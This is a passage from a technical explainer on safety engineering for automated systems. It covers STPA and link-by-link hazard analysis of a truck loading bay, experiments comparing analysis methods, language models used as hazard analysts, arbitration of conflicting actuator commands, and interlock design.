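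A program can do some of the work. Baumgart and colleagues exported their sequence diagrams and used a short program to turn them into a table, with rows for the machines and for the communication between them. Experts then filled in the possible failures and effects. They also added a column for location, because the same failure can have different consequences in different places. If the remote control connects to the wrong hauler where people may be working, the unexpected movement could kill someone, and they rated the severity 9 out of 10. If that hauler is at a charger, the movement damages the equipment and halts production, which they rated 6.

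A trace often passes through a person, and analysts may end it there, assuming that the person will correct the problem. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators on one such assumption. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response and the repeated MCAS activations were inconsistent with the hazard's original rating of "Major". After the accidents, Boeing and the FAA reviewed an analysis of the whole trim system, including its upstream and downstream interfaces. They found another, extremely unlikely failure in the flight control computer that was safe only if the pilots reacted in time. Boeing added a monitor to detect this failure and shut down the erroneous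 command.

The questions cover only links shown on the diagram, and each deals with a change to a single flow, so analysts can miss a hazard that needs two unrelated deviations.

### How STPA asks the same questions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the *STPA Handbook* teaches, starts from a smaller set of links. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure and lists the commands that each controller can give. These are control actions. A control action is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances, and there are four ways for that to happen:

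- the controller does not give the command when the situation requires it;
- the controller gives the command when doing so is hazardous;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

In the bay, one unsafe control action would be the controller giving the loader permission to enter while the trailer is not against the dock. The analyst then works out how this could happen. The controller might have a badly written rule, or it might apply a good rule to false information about the truck. If the controller is a person, the causes include unclear displays and misunderstanding what the machine is doing.

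The "truck parked" message is feedback, not a command, so STPA reaches it only in this last step, as a possible cause. The link-by-link search starts with the message and works forward. STPA therefore spends less time on flows that could never matter. The link-by-link search treats heat, force and material the same way as commands, as long as someone has drawn them. With STPA, the loader's push would come up only if an analyst thought of it when asking why the truck might move after a correct command to stop.

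### One position estimate, two decisions

The positioning row is the most important in the bay's table. The route planner uses the position estimate to decide where to stop the truck, and the bay controller relies on the same estimate, through the "truck parked" message, to decide when the loader may enter. Here are the answers to the six questions for that message.

| If "truck parked" is | What follows | Hazard? |
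|---|---|---|
| absent | The controller gives no permission and the loader waits. | no |
| unwanted | An old message arrives again while the next truck is still reversing, and the loader drives out towards it. | yes |
| wrong | The truck has stopped short of the dock, and the loader drives into the gap. | yes |
| early | The truck is at the dock but its brake is not yet on, and the loader's first push moves it. | yes |
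| late | The loader starts late. | no |
| too long | The message remains in force after the truck begins to leave, and the loader enters a moving trailer. | yes |

To trace the wrong message, suppose positioning estimates that the truck is half a metre closer to the dock than it is. The route planner reverses the truck until the estimated position matches the dock, which leaves the truck half a metre short. Positioning then sends "truck parked" because its estimate matches the dock. The bay controller gives its permission, and the loader's front wheels drop into the gap between the dock and the trailer.

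The route planner, the bay controller and the loader have all met their specifications. The positioning system may have met its specification too. A half-metre error could be acceptable for driving across a yard, and if the truck's manufacturer wrote the specification for that use, no component has failed.

The stop and the message both depend on the same position estimate, so they are not independent evidence that the truck has docked. The remote operator, who confirms that the loader may proceed, has three inputs, and two of them also depend on positioning. The position comes from it directly, and the status comes from the bay controller, which relied on it. Only the camera picture from the person detector is independent, and those cameras may point at the places where people walk rather than at the edge of the dock.

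The same row shows one way the bay's main hazard, a truck that moves while the loader is inside, can occur. Suppose the floor is wet and the loader's push slides the truck with its wheels locked. If positioning relies mainly on wheel rotation once the truck has parked, it reports a speed of zero. The route planner, emergency braking and the bay controller all depend on that speed, so the first two do not respond to the movement and the bay controller leaves the loader's permission in force.

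A dock switch that closes when the trailer presses against it would give the bay controller a source independent of positioning, much as the second sensor gave MCAS an independent source. The switch would also add a link to the diagram, with six more questions to ask about that link.

### Experiments on the methods

Thomas's MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues that traditional techniques overlook flawed requirements, harmful interactions and software errors. Few experiments have tested whether people who use STPA find more of these problems.

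*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and with fault tree analysis (FTA), which works backwards from a known hazard through the combinations of events that could cause it. The experiment randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time, and wrote a joint list of software safety requirements. The averages were as follows.

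| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| FTA | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, as was the extra time that STPA took. The paper calls the first column "recall", which normally means the fraction of the true items that someone finds, but nobody knew the true list here. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner instead divided each technique's count by the total that all three techniques reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which would suggest that they added the lists together without removing duplicates. If so, a technique that did no better than the others would score 33%, and FMEA scored almost exactly that. The column would then measure how many requirements the groups wrote down and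 give little indication of how many they missed.

STPA's lead is partly due to extra time. The STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took about 23% longer, so they reported only about 10% more per minute. They also came close to the two-hour limit, and more time might have lengthened their lists. Each group produced one list per task, so the comparison has only nine lists, three for each technique, and one unusually diligent group could shift the result.

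The students had little experience with safety analysis and received two hours of training in each technique. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that even someone who already works in system safety needs a few weeks to become familiar with STPA. The experiment therefore shows what beginners write down, and professionals could differ in either direction.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared these three techniques. The earlier experiments they describe compared different kinds of fault tree and had between seven and 27 participants each. They also describe a case study by Leveson and others, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson was not a neutral judge of STPA, because she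 developed it.

The same difficulty affects the rover study by Hulse and colleagues. They found that FRDL identified the causes and effects of hazards better than a traditional failure analysis did, but they compared it with other diagrams only qualitatively. Because they studied only one system and the analysts had designed the notation themselves, the study cannot separate the benefit of the diagram from the analysts' skill, and engineers new to FRDL might not get the same improvement.

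### Applications without a comparison

Other studies apply link-by-link questions to a realistic design and report the results. Stefanakos and colleagues worked on a two-armed robot that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when staff must stay away from the radiation. With clinicians, engineers and patient representatives, they drew the procedure as eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then applied the SHARD guide words to the steps and used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

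The analysis led the team to tighten all 19 of the original requirements and add eight new ones. For example, the robot originally had to respond to a command in less than a second. Under the revised requirement, it carries out a command only after all the safety conditions hold, and the one-second limit starts then. The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

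Stefanakos and colleagues report that many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of the system's state rather than component failures. This supports the argument for studying interactions, but the result is partly due to the method. Two of SHARD's five guide words are about timing, so a team that applies them to every step will find many timing hazards. The team also believes that combining SHARD with STPA revealed hazards that either technique alone would probably have missed. The study provides no test of this, because the team deliberately limited STPA to human actions and left technical faults to SHARD. They worked from a model of the procedure, rated severity qualitatively, and present the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof of safety.

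*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) extends the search to links between a person and an AI system. In its five-step method, an analyst draws the activities of both, marks each point where one passes something to the other, applies general failure questions, adapts these to the application, and traces each failure upstream and downstream. The questions break "wrong" into more specific failures. For example, the analyst asks whether the output changes when the same input is repeated, whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and whether the system reports how confident it is. Other questions cover whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

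Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing sequence. A controller who can't understand the recommendations may start to ignore the system altogether, or may accept them anyway. The original six questions would probably miss this failure, because the recommendation can arrive on time and be correct. The example shows that someone can carry out the steps, but Larwood and colleagues did not compare their method with another or try it on a real system, so the steps may only make the tables longer rather than find more hazards.

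A better way to test any of these methods would be to give independent teams the design documents of a system that later had accidents, without telling them about the accidents, and count how many of the known hazards each team found. This test would still cover only hazards that had already led to accidents.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Working through hundreds of similar questions is tedious, so researchers have begun to give the task to large language models. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether careful prompting could produce a credible HAZOP for a portable water-production system. The prompts split the work into several steps and included worked examples. Experts on the system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues think such tools could help early in hazard identification, alongside the usual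 process, but advise caution.

The test covered only one system and relied on expert opinion to judge the results, so it cannot show how often a model would miss something important. A reviewer can cross out a silly entry in a few seconds, but noticing a missing hazard is much harder, particularly after reading a long, fluent list that seems complete.

*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a more exact approach for nuclear safety. A language model first extracts the plant's functions, configurations, systems and components from a description and links each component to failure modes from a fixed list, such as "fail to start" for a pump. Analysts can inspect and correct this intermediate model before a set of rules converts it into a fault tree.

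Kim and colleagues score the result by comparing its minimal cut sets with those of a reference tree. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree. For example, if either of two pumps can cool a reactor, the failure of both pumps is a minimal cut set. Trees with different shapes can have the same cut sets, so the score depends on the trees' logic, not their layout. Precision is the fraction of the model's cut sets that appear in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's cut sets that the model reproduced.

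This recall is measured against a definite list, unlike the figure in the Stuttgart experiment. But the score measures agreement with the reference, so the model's precision would fall if it found a real hazard missing from the reference. The fixed list of failure modes suits pumps and valves that break, but it has no obvious entry for a computer that correctly follows a bad rule, as in the batch reactor, or for a position estimate that is accurate enough for the yard but not for the dock.

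*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes hazard analysis using STPA by a language model that validates its own work. Self-checking can catch slips and inconsistencies, but if the model tends to overlook a type of hazard, it could miss it both when writing the analysis and when checking it.

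## Two functions that command the same actuator

An actuator, such as a brake, throttle or steering motor, turns a command into a physical effect. In the loading bay, both the route planner and emergency braking send commands to the truck's brake. Anyone can spot this kind of coupling in seconds by looking for an actuator that receives more than one command, but it is much harder to decide what the brake should do when the commands conflict.

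Software engineers call a unit of functionality such as cruise control a feature. A feature interaction occurs when one feature affects the behaviour of another, and some interactions are wanted. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) tests a driving system in which cruise control may speed up to follow the car ahead just as a pedestrian steps into the road. The pedestrian-protection function should then override cruise control. But if cruise control overrides emergency braking to keep pace with the car ahead, the result may be a collision. In both cases one function overrides another, so engineers have to compare the outcome with the safety requirements to tell whether the interaction is wanted.

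The way companies build cars makes such conflicts likely. Suppliers develop the functions independently and the car maker integrates them, as Juarez explains in a thesis on automotive safety features. Joyce (2008) proposed defining feature interactions in cars by the set of actuators that the features influence. A team that looks for conflicts this way should group actuators that act on the same part of the vehicle. For example, the truck's route planner also commands the motor, so it can drive the wheels while emergency braking is slowing them, and no single column of the table shows this conflict.

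If no rule resolves a conflict between two commands, the outcome may depend on something arbitrary, such as which message arrives last. *SHACR* (2026), a study of home automation, warns that contradictory commands can leave an actuator in an undefined state or make it oscillate.

### Four ways to resolve a conflict

An arbitration rule determines which command reaches an actuator when several components send one. The simplest rule is a fixed priority, under which, for example, emergency braking always overrides the driver. A fixed priority is easy to understand, but the highest-priority command will sometimes be the wrong one to execute.

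Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a fixed priority ranking with emergency braking at the top. They corrupted the estimates that the driver-assistance software OpenPilot made of the distance to the car ahead and the road's curvature, to imitate misleading patches on the road or on the other car. When both estimates were wrong, a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 69.17% of accidents. Adding emergency braking lowered this to between 50% and 51.67%. Chen and colleagues blame the priority rule. Many of the accidents were lane departures, which a driver can prevent by steering, but emergency braking overrode the driver.

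The paper's results make that explanation doubtful. The runs with emergency braking also included a check that blocks commands outside a set range. With this check but no emergency braking, the driver prevented only 38.33% of accidents. Adding emergency braking raised that figure by 12 to 13 percentage points. No run combined the driver and emergency braking without the check, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the priority rule. It does show that two safety measures together can prevent fewer accidents than one of them alone.

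Priority can also depend on circumstances. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe a car approaching a traffic light that is about to turn red. The car ahead accelerates through the junction, and cruise control commands acceleration to follow it while the traffic-sign function commands braking. A sensible rule is to give the traffic-sign function priority if the car can stop safely and cruise control priority otherwise. Whether the car can stop safely depends on its speed and position, the distance to the car behind, the road and the weather, so the arbitration needs inputs for these, and any of them can be wrong.

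A third option is to combine the commands. For a brake, this would usually mean applying the hardest braking that any function demands. Chu (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, criticises "winner-takes-all" schemes because the losing function may also be meeting an important requirement. Chu's method for drones temporarily lowers the performance of conflicting functions so that each still achieves part of its aim. For example, a function that keeps a drone inside a boundary and one that keeps it away from another aircraft could each keep a smaller distance.

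Compromise matters because sometimes no command satisfies every requirement. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) notes that this often triggers a cautious fallback that freezes the robot. With many robots, it can be hard to tell which requirements conflict. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) studied safety filters, which adjust robots' commands to keep every pair a safe distance apart. In 52 cases where no set of commands satisfied all the constraints, its method identified the pair responsible. Relaxing that pair's constraint restored a solution in 94% of cases, while simpler guesses, such as relaxing the constraint on the closest pair, worked in only 4% to 6%. Someone still has to decide whether those two robots can safely come closer together.

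The remaining option is mutual exclusion, which allows only one of the functions to be active at a time. Chen and colleagues note that some cars disable emergency braking completely when driver assistance is on, and Uber had done the same on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. This removes the conflict, but also the protection that emergency braking provides. Mutual exclusion also makes the handover between functions critical, as with the quarry hauler that could end up with two controllers or none. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes handovers and resets after which the driving software registers the vehicle as ready while the vehicle rejects its commands, although nothing looks broken.

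### Choosing a command and forbidding an action

Arbitration chooses between commands, whereas an interlock blocks an action. When there is only one command, arbitration passes it on, but an interlock may still block it. However, the interlock does not by itself supply a better command.

Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, built a decision-making system that keeps the two jobs apart. Each behaviour, such as "follow lane" or "change lane left", states the conditions under which it applies. The system then works as follows:

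1. The arbitrator discards the behaviours that do not apply in the present situation.
2. It ranks the rest by a chosen scheme, such as fixed priority, a set sequence or lowest cost.
3. It obtains a command from the highest-ranked behaviour.
4. A separate verifier checks that command. If the command fails, the arbitrator tries the next behaviour.
5. If every command fails, the arbitrator reports that it has no safe option.

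The verifier acts much like an interlock. For a car, it requires each behaviour to supply a fail-safe path along with its plan, and rejects the command if that path overlaps any place other vehicles could be in the worst case. To test this, Spieker and colleagues deliberately made the conditions for changing lanes too optimistic, then simulated another car approaching fast in the target lane. Without the verifier, the car started to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With it, the arbitrator fell back on following the lane, and the car waited until the other one had passed.

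This is one constructed scenario, with the kind of fault the verifier was meant to catch. As Spieker and colleagues acknowledge, safety now depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions. They also add an emergency stop as a last resort and exempt it from verification, so that the car always has a command to carry out. An unverified stop is reasonable on an empty road but can be dangerous in traffic, as in the earlier roundabout example.

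### Testing priority rules that engineers have already written

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues worked with IEE, a car-parts supplier in Luxembourg, on a driving system with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four send commands to the brake and the throttle. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of priority rules, so there were two versions of the system to test.

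The tests ran in a simulator. Each scenario had the car under test, a car ahead, a pedestrian crossing the road and one traffic sign, and the search could vary their positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the thickness of the fog. Each of the five safety requirements, such as avoiding pedestrians and stopping at a stop sign, was the responsibility of one function. To exclude failures caused by a single faulty function, a test counted as an interaction failure only if the complete system broke a requirement that the responsible function met when it ran alone in the same scenario.

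An evolutionary algorithm looked for such scenarios. It started with varied random ones, recombined and altered them, and kept those that came closest to a failure. To measure closeness, it scored each scenario for every pairing of a branch in the arbitration code with a safety requirement. A branch is one of the alternative paths that a program can take. At each step of the simulation, the score was:

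- 2 + *b* if the code did not execute the branch;
- 1 + *u* if the code executed the branch but did not replace the responsible function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking;
- *f* if the code did replace the command in this way.

Here *b*, *u* and *f* measure how far the scenario was from executing the branch, from an unsafe override and from breaking the requirement, respectively. For pedestrian protection, *f* depends on the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The algorithm converts each raw distance *x* to *x*/(*x* + 1), which keeps it between 0 and 1. A scenario's score is its lowest value at any step, and a score of zero means the car broke the requirement during an unsafe override.

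The study compared this combined score with two simpler ones. The coverage-based score only guides tests toward executing every branch. The failure-based score also guides them toward violating the requirements, but ignores overrides. The study ran each score 20 times on each version, for 12 hours per run and 1,440 hours in all. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found per run.

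| What guided the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, overrides and requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every run in every setting executed all the branches of the arbitration code. A team that stopped testing at full branch coverage could therefore have missed nearly all of these failures. Testing the branch that favours cruise control only on an empty road reveals little about what that branch does when a pedestrian is crossing.

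The three settings performed alike for the first two hours, after which the combined score had a statistically significant lead on both versions. The combined score differs from failure-based testing only in its term for overrides, so the gain must come from looking for moments when the arbitration makes a command less safe.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed IEE's experts four of the failures, chosen at random. The experts had not known about any of them, agreed that interactions had caused all four, and found ways to change the rules to avoid them. This is good evidence that capable engineers can overlook conflicts in rules they wrote themselves. However, the paper's introduction applies the experts' confirmation to the detected failures in general, although they reviewed only four.

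The averages also don't show how many failures the search missed, because the total was unknown. Unlike an exhaustive check of the logic, a search cannot rule out failures. The scenarios had only one pedestrian and one car ahead. The score is based on the assumption that harder braking is always safer, so it would not guide the search towards cases where needless braking causes a crash from behind.

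### Repairing the rules automatically

In the doctoral dissertation *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem (2019) calls priority rules of this kind too complex to repair by hand. In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the repair on two systems with the same four functions. Each system had 204 rules in a fixed order. At every time step, the system activates the function named by the first rule whose condition holds.

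In one of the failures, the car was following another at more than 50 km/h when it reached a 50 km/h speed-limit sign. The cruise-control rule came before the speed-limit rule, so the car kept pace with the car ahead instead of slowing down. The repair program swapped the two rules and increased the distance at which the speed-limit rule takes effect, which gave the car room to slow down before the sign.

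The program, ARIEL, checks which rule was active when each test failed and gives more weight to severe failures. It then changes a threshold or an operator in a suspicious rule, or moves the rule up or down the list, and runs all the tests again. It keeps repairs that fix some of the failures and builds on them. One system began with four failing tests out of nine and the other with two out of seven. ARIEL made every test pass in all 20 runs on each system, taking an average of five hours for one and 11 for the other. The best of the simpler methods, a random search that made several changes at a time, fully repaired one system in 12 of 20 runs and the other in five.

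When the engineers saw a failing test, they nearly always suggested adding a rule for that situation. They later agreed that adjusting existing rules was better where possible, because a long list of rules is hard to maintain and new ones can introduce faults. ARIEL never adds a rule, so it cannot fix a failure caused by a missing one.

"Repaired" here means that the rules pass the nine or seven tests that guided the repair. Those tests executed every branch, but the 2018 experiment showed that this guarantees little. Running the 2018 search on the repaired rules would be a much stronger test.

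### Finding conflicts in code and specifications

Simulation is slow, so other researchers look for conflicts directly in a system's code or written requirements. *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software Using Lightweight Analysis* extracts function calls, variable assignments and messages from a program and matches them against five patterns that suggest an interaction. The study applied this analysis to Autonomoose, the University of Waterloo's driving software. The analysis produces warnings, and engineers still have to decide which describe real interactions and which of those are harmful.

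*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) looks beyond actuator conflicts to other flaws in the mission logic of open-source drone software. The evidence for such a flaw may be spread over several components whose message links are set up only at runtime, and the drone may misbehave without any program crashing. For each suspected flaw, the method predicts a specific wrong behaviour and then tries to reproduce it in simulation, which should spare engineers many false alarms.

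Language models may help earlier, when the requirements exist only as text. *Preparing for Super-Reactivity* (Harel and Marron, 2024) proposes a tool that would find unstated conflicts between separately written rules, such as a rule to follow another vehicle and a rule that sets a maximum speed. The tool would write down which rule takes priority when that is obvious and ask the engineers when it is not, for instance if the leader of a convoy is speeding. ARIEL repaired nearly the same conflict after it had reached the code. The paper is a research plan, though, and gives no figures on how many such conflicts a model would find.

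*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a proof of concept meant to detect flaws in diagrams of an emergency-braking function. In one example the car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian, and in another the decision to brake depends on a laser sensor the car does not have. Both flaws are easy to detect. Matching each input to a source, as was done when drawing the bay's diagram, would reveal the missing sensor without a language model.

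### The truck's brake

A diagram shows where two commands can conflict, but not when. The brake's column in the bay's table is the same whether the truck is reversing, docking or parked. The six questions for each link do not show when either, because each considers a change to only one flow, and two commands can conflict even when each is correct by its own specification.

A team can look for dangerous moments by taking each pair of functions that command the same actuator and asking what command each would send in each phase of the work. IEE's four functions form six pairs, and the truck's brake has only one pair. The table below assumes that the truck applies the harder of the two braking commands, which seems the obvious rule.

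| Situation | Route planner sends | Emergency braking sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps behind the reversing truck | light braking | full braking | The truck stops, as it should. |
| The truck is half a metre from the dock | light braking | full braking, because the dock is close | The truck never docks. |
| The loader is inside the trailer | full braking | nothing | The brake stays on, as it should. |
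| The truck has pinned someone against the dock | release | full braking, because the person is close | The person stays trapped. |

The first two rows have identical commands but require opposite responses, so a rule based only on the two commands cannot handle both correctly. If emergency braking always had priority, the truck would stop short of the dock. Switching emergency braking off for the last metre would remove the protection where the truck could crush someone.

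The arbitration therefore needs more information. For the last metre, the team could limit the truck to crawling speed and prevent the approaching dock from triggering emergency braking, but only while the person detector reports a clear bay. At present that report goes to the bay controller and the remote operator, not to the truck, so the diagram needs a new link. The arbitration should also have its own box, since it now has inputs and rules that can be wrong. The change makes the person detector more critical, although the loader can block its view.

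The case of the trapped person shows that the diagram is missing another link, one that lets someone override emergency braking. The remote operator can tell the route planner to resume, but emergency braking would still hold the brake on. The team has to decide who may release the brake and what they must be able to see before doing so.

Restarting is also risky. In IEE's system, pedestrian protection and emergency braking accelerate the car back to its earlier speed once the danger has passed and the road is clear. In the bay, someone who has fallen behind the truck may lie too low for the sensors. Emergency braking would then withdraw its demand, and the route planner, now the only function sending a command, would start reversing the truck again. No priority rule can prevent this, because only one command remains. The truck needs an interlock that keeps it still until there is positive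 evidence that the bay is clear.

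## The explicit interlock

An interlock that keeps the truck still until the bay is clear does four things. It senses a condition, applies logic to what it senses, blocks an action when the logic is not satisfied, and goes to a predefined state when one of its components fails.

Older definitions are looser. *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), from NIOSH, the American workplace safety research institute, defines an interlock as any device that keeps a system safe without an operator's intervention, which includes fuses and pressure relief valves. It names only two parts, a sensing element and an operating element, presumably because the logic was often just the wiring between them. A footnote excludes software but adds that software interlocks should have the same attributes.

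### Choosing the four parts

An interlock should sense the condition that matters as directly as possible. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, gives the example of a reactor with a stirrer. If the blades fall off, the shaft keeps turning, so a rotation sensor on the shaft doesn't detect the loss, but measuring the shaft's torque does. In the bay, the "brake on" signal should come from the brake itself, because a signal that repeats the route planner's command doesn't show whether the brake is on.

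An interlock's logic is usually short, often just a list of conditions that must all hold. The wording of each condition matters more than the logic. "No loader detected in the trailer" is weaker than "the loader is out" because it is also true when the sensor has failed. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone can verify a safe state. The same rule suits a single condition, which would count as unmet until verified.

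The interlock should block the action near the actuator. If it stops the truck through the route planner, it works only when the route planner does. Cutting the motor's power avoids this dependence, and HSE considers it normally practicable for a protective signal to act directly on the final contactor, the heavy-duty switch that feeds the motor.

The state on failure is the part designers most easily forget. NIOSH describes a press that should have moved only when its operators pressed all their palm buttons. In 1967 the case of one man's left-hand switch broke and the switch failed in the "pressed" state, so the press came down on his left hand while he was pressing only the right-hand button. Designers can often choose the better state with a spring. In the batch reactor, for example, springs could close the catalyst valve and open the cooling-water valve whenever the power failed.

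Cutting power does not help when safety depends on something that has to keep running, such as emergency cooling. In those cases, HSE asks for reserve supplies. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes a fail-silent design, which shuts the faulty component out, from a fail-operational one, which reaches a safe state while keeping the original function. A truck at a dock can usually stop, but a drone over a crowd can't switch off its motors.

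### Permissives and trips

A permissive is an interlock that must be satisfied before an action may start. A trip stops an action under way if a required condition no longer holds. The guard on a dangerous machine usually needs both. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the interlock on a movable guard to prevent the machine from starting until the guard is closed, and to command a stop whenever it opens. If someone could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. According to the equipment maker ABB, the regulation takes full effect on 20 January 2027, and an older directive applies until then.

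HSE uses "interlock" only for devices that prevent an action and treats trips separately, so a plant's list of interlocks may not include its trips.

When its condition is met again, a permissive can simply allow the action, but HSE advises that a trip should not reset itself without good justification. Someone may have fallen behind the truck, where the sensors cannot detect them, so the trip should hold until somebody has looked there and pressed a reset button. NIOSH also prefers a manual reset wherever there is doubt. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

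### One at a time, and in the right order

The Machinery Regulation requires mutual exclusion where a machine has more than one control position, so that using one position prevents the use of the others. Stop controls are exempt, so a person at any position can still stop the machine. The quarry hauler with a handheld remote control needed the same arrangement, including the exemption for stop controls.

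A forced sequence makes steps happen in a set order. The classic device is the trapped key. On an electric kiln, the power switch holds a key that comes out only when the power is off. The same key unlocks the kiln door, and the door lock then holds it until the door is closed and locked again. Nobody can turn the power back on while the door is open, because the key is in the door lock. This needs no software, but it works only if there is a single key, since a spare would let someone turn the power on with the door open.

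NIOSH also describes an accident in which a forced sequence might have helped. A foundry released molten metal from its furnace onto wet sand, and the eruption burned three workers. The foreman had not sounded the furnace's alarm. The workers argued that an interlock should have kept the furnace doors shut until the alarm had sounded, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts in their favour. The interlock might have given them time to get away, but the metal would still have landed on wet sand.

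Newer technology lets engineers enforce longer and more complicated sequences. Brazier (2017) argues in *Interlocking isolation valves* that "less is more" for isolation valves, which cut off part of a plant. One reason for restraint is that a long sequence will eventually be used in a situation its author did not foresee, where it blocks the right next step.

### Interlocks on modes

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the system is doing at the time. The Defense Department's guide uses "mode" for the way a system is operating, such as maintenance or transit, and "state" for a condition of its design. "Weapons armed" is a safe state when a vehicle is engaging a target but not when it is in storage.

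A mode interlock permits an action only in certain modes. Under the guide's seventh design precept, the system should start in the intended state, change modes and states safely and verifiably, and prevent hazardous combinations and transitions. The system should reject any command that is invalid in its current state and alert the operator immediately. Otherwise the operator may believe the command worked.

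Normally the system must be in a verifiable safe state before it changes mode. The guide makes an exception when the new mode is safer in the circumstances. Without this exception, a faulty sensor could prevent a runaway vehicle from entering its emergency mode. The guide also suggests considering a limit on how long safety-critical commands remain valid. A similar limit on messages would stop the system from acting on the old "truck parked" message when it arrives again while the next truck is reversing.

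Factories have the same problem when a technician needs to watch a machine run with its guard open. The Machinery Regulation allows an operating mode for this if selecting it simultaneously disables every other mode, permits hazardous movement only while someone holds a control down and only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevents anyone from setting the machine off by touching its sensors. If a designer can't meet all these conditions at once, selecting the mode must activate other protection.

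A vehicle with five driving modes, three weapon modes and two learning modes has 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, and 30 × 29 = 870 possible changes between them. Listing the permitted changes and refusing the rest is safer than listing the dangerous changes, because whoever writes the list will probably forget some.

### Where interlocks rank

An interlock acts on the system, whereas an alarm only alerts a person to a problem, and a written procedure gives the person instructions. Removing the hazard by design makes all three unnecessary. The Defense Department's guide repeats the order of preference in MIL-STD-882E, the American military's safety standard, which ranks safety measures from most to least effective.

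| Rank | Measure | In the bay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | Unhitch the cab and drive it away before the loader enters. |
| 2 | Alter the design to reduce the risk | Limit the truck to crawling speed near the dock. |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Fit an interlock that holds the truck while the loader is inside. |
| 4 | Provide warnings | Sound a siren if the trailer leaves the dock. |
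| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Instruct the remote operator to check the camera picture before confirming. |

The measures at the bottom rank low because a person has to do the right thing every time. For planning, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. If the loader is about to enter at the wrong moment once a week, an operator who misses one case in ten would let it in about five times a year, and one who misses one in 100 would let it in about once every two years.

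Those figures are design assumptions, not measurements from a particular plant. NIOSH looked for accident statistics that would show the advantages and disadvantages of interlocks, but found that the available data did not record causes well enough. At that time, at least, the ranking was based more on reasoning about how people and devices fail than on accident counts.

It also has sensible exceptions. NIOSH accepts that manual controls may be the most practical choice for a very short job. A person who responds to an alarm can notice smoke, or a child in the bay, even if no designer wrote a condition for either. Removing one hazard can also introduce another. For example, an unhitched trailer may tip forward when a heavy loader drives to its front end. The team then has to support the trailer, or go back to keeping the cab attached and fitting the interlock.

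### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files.

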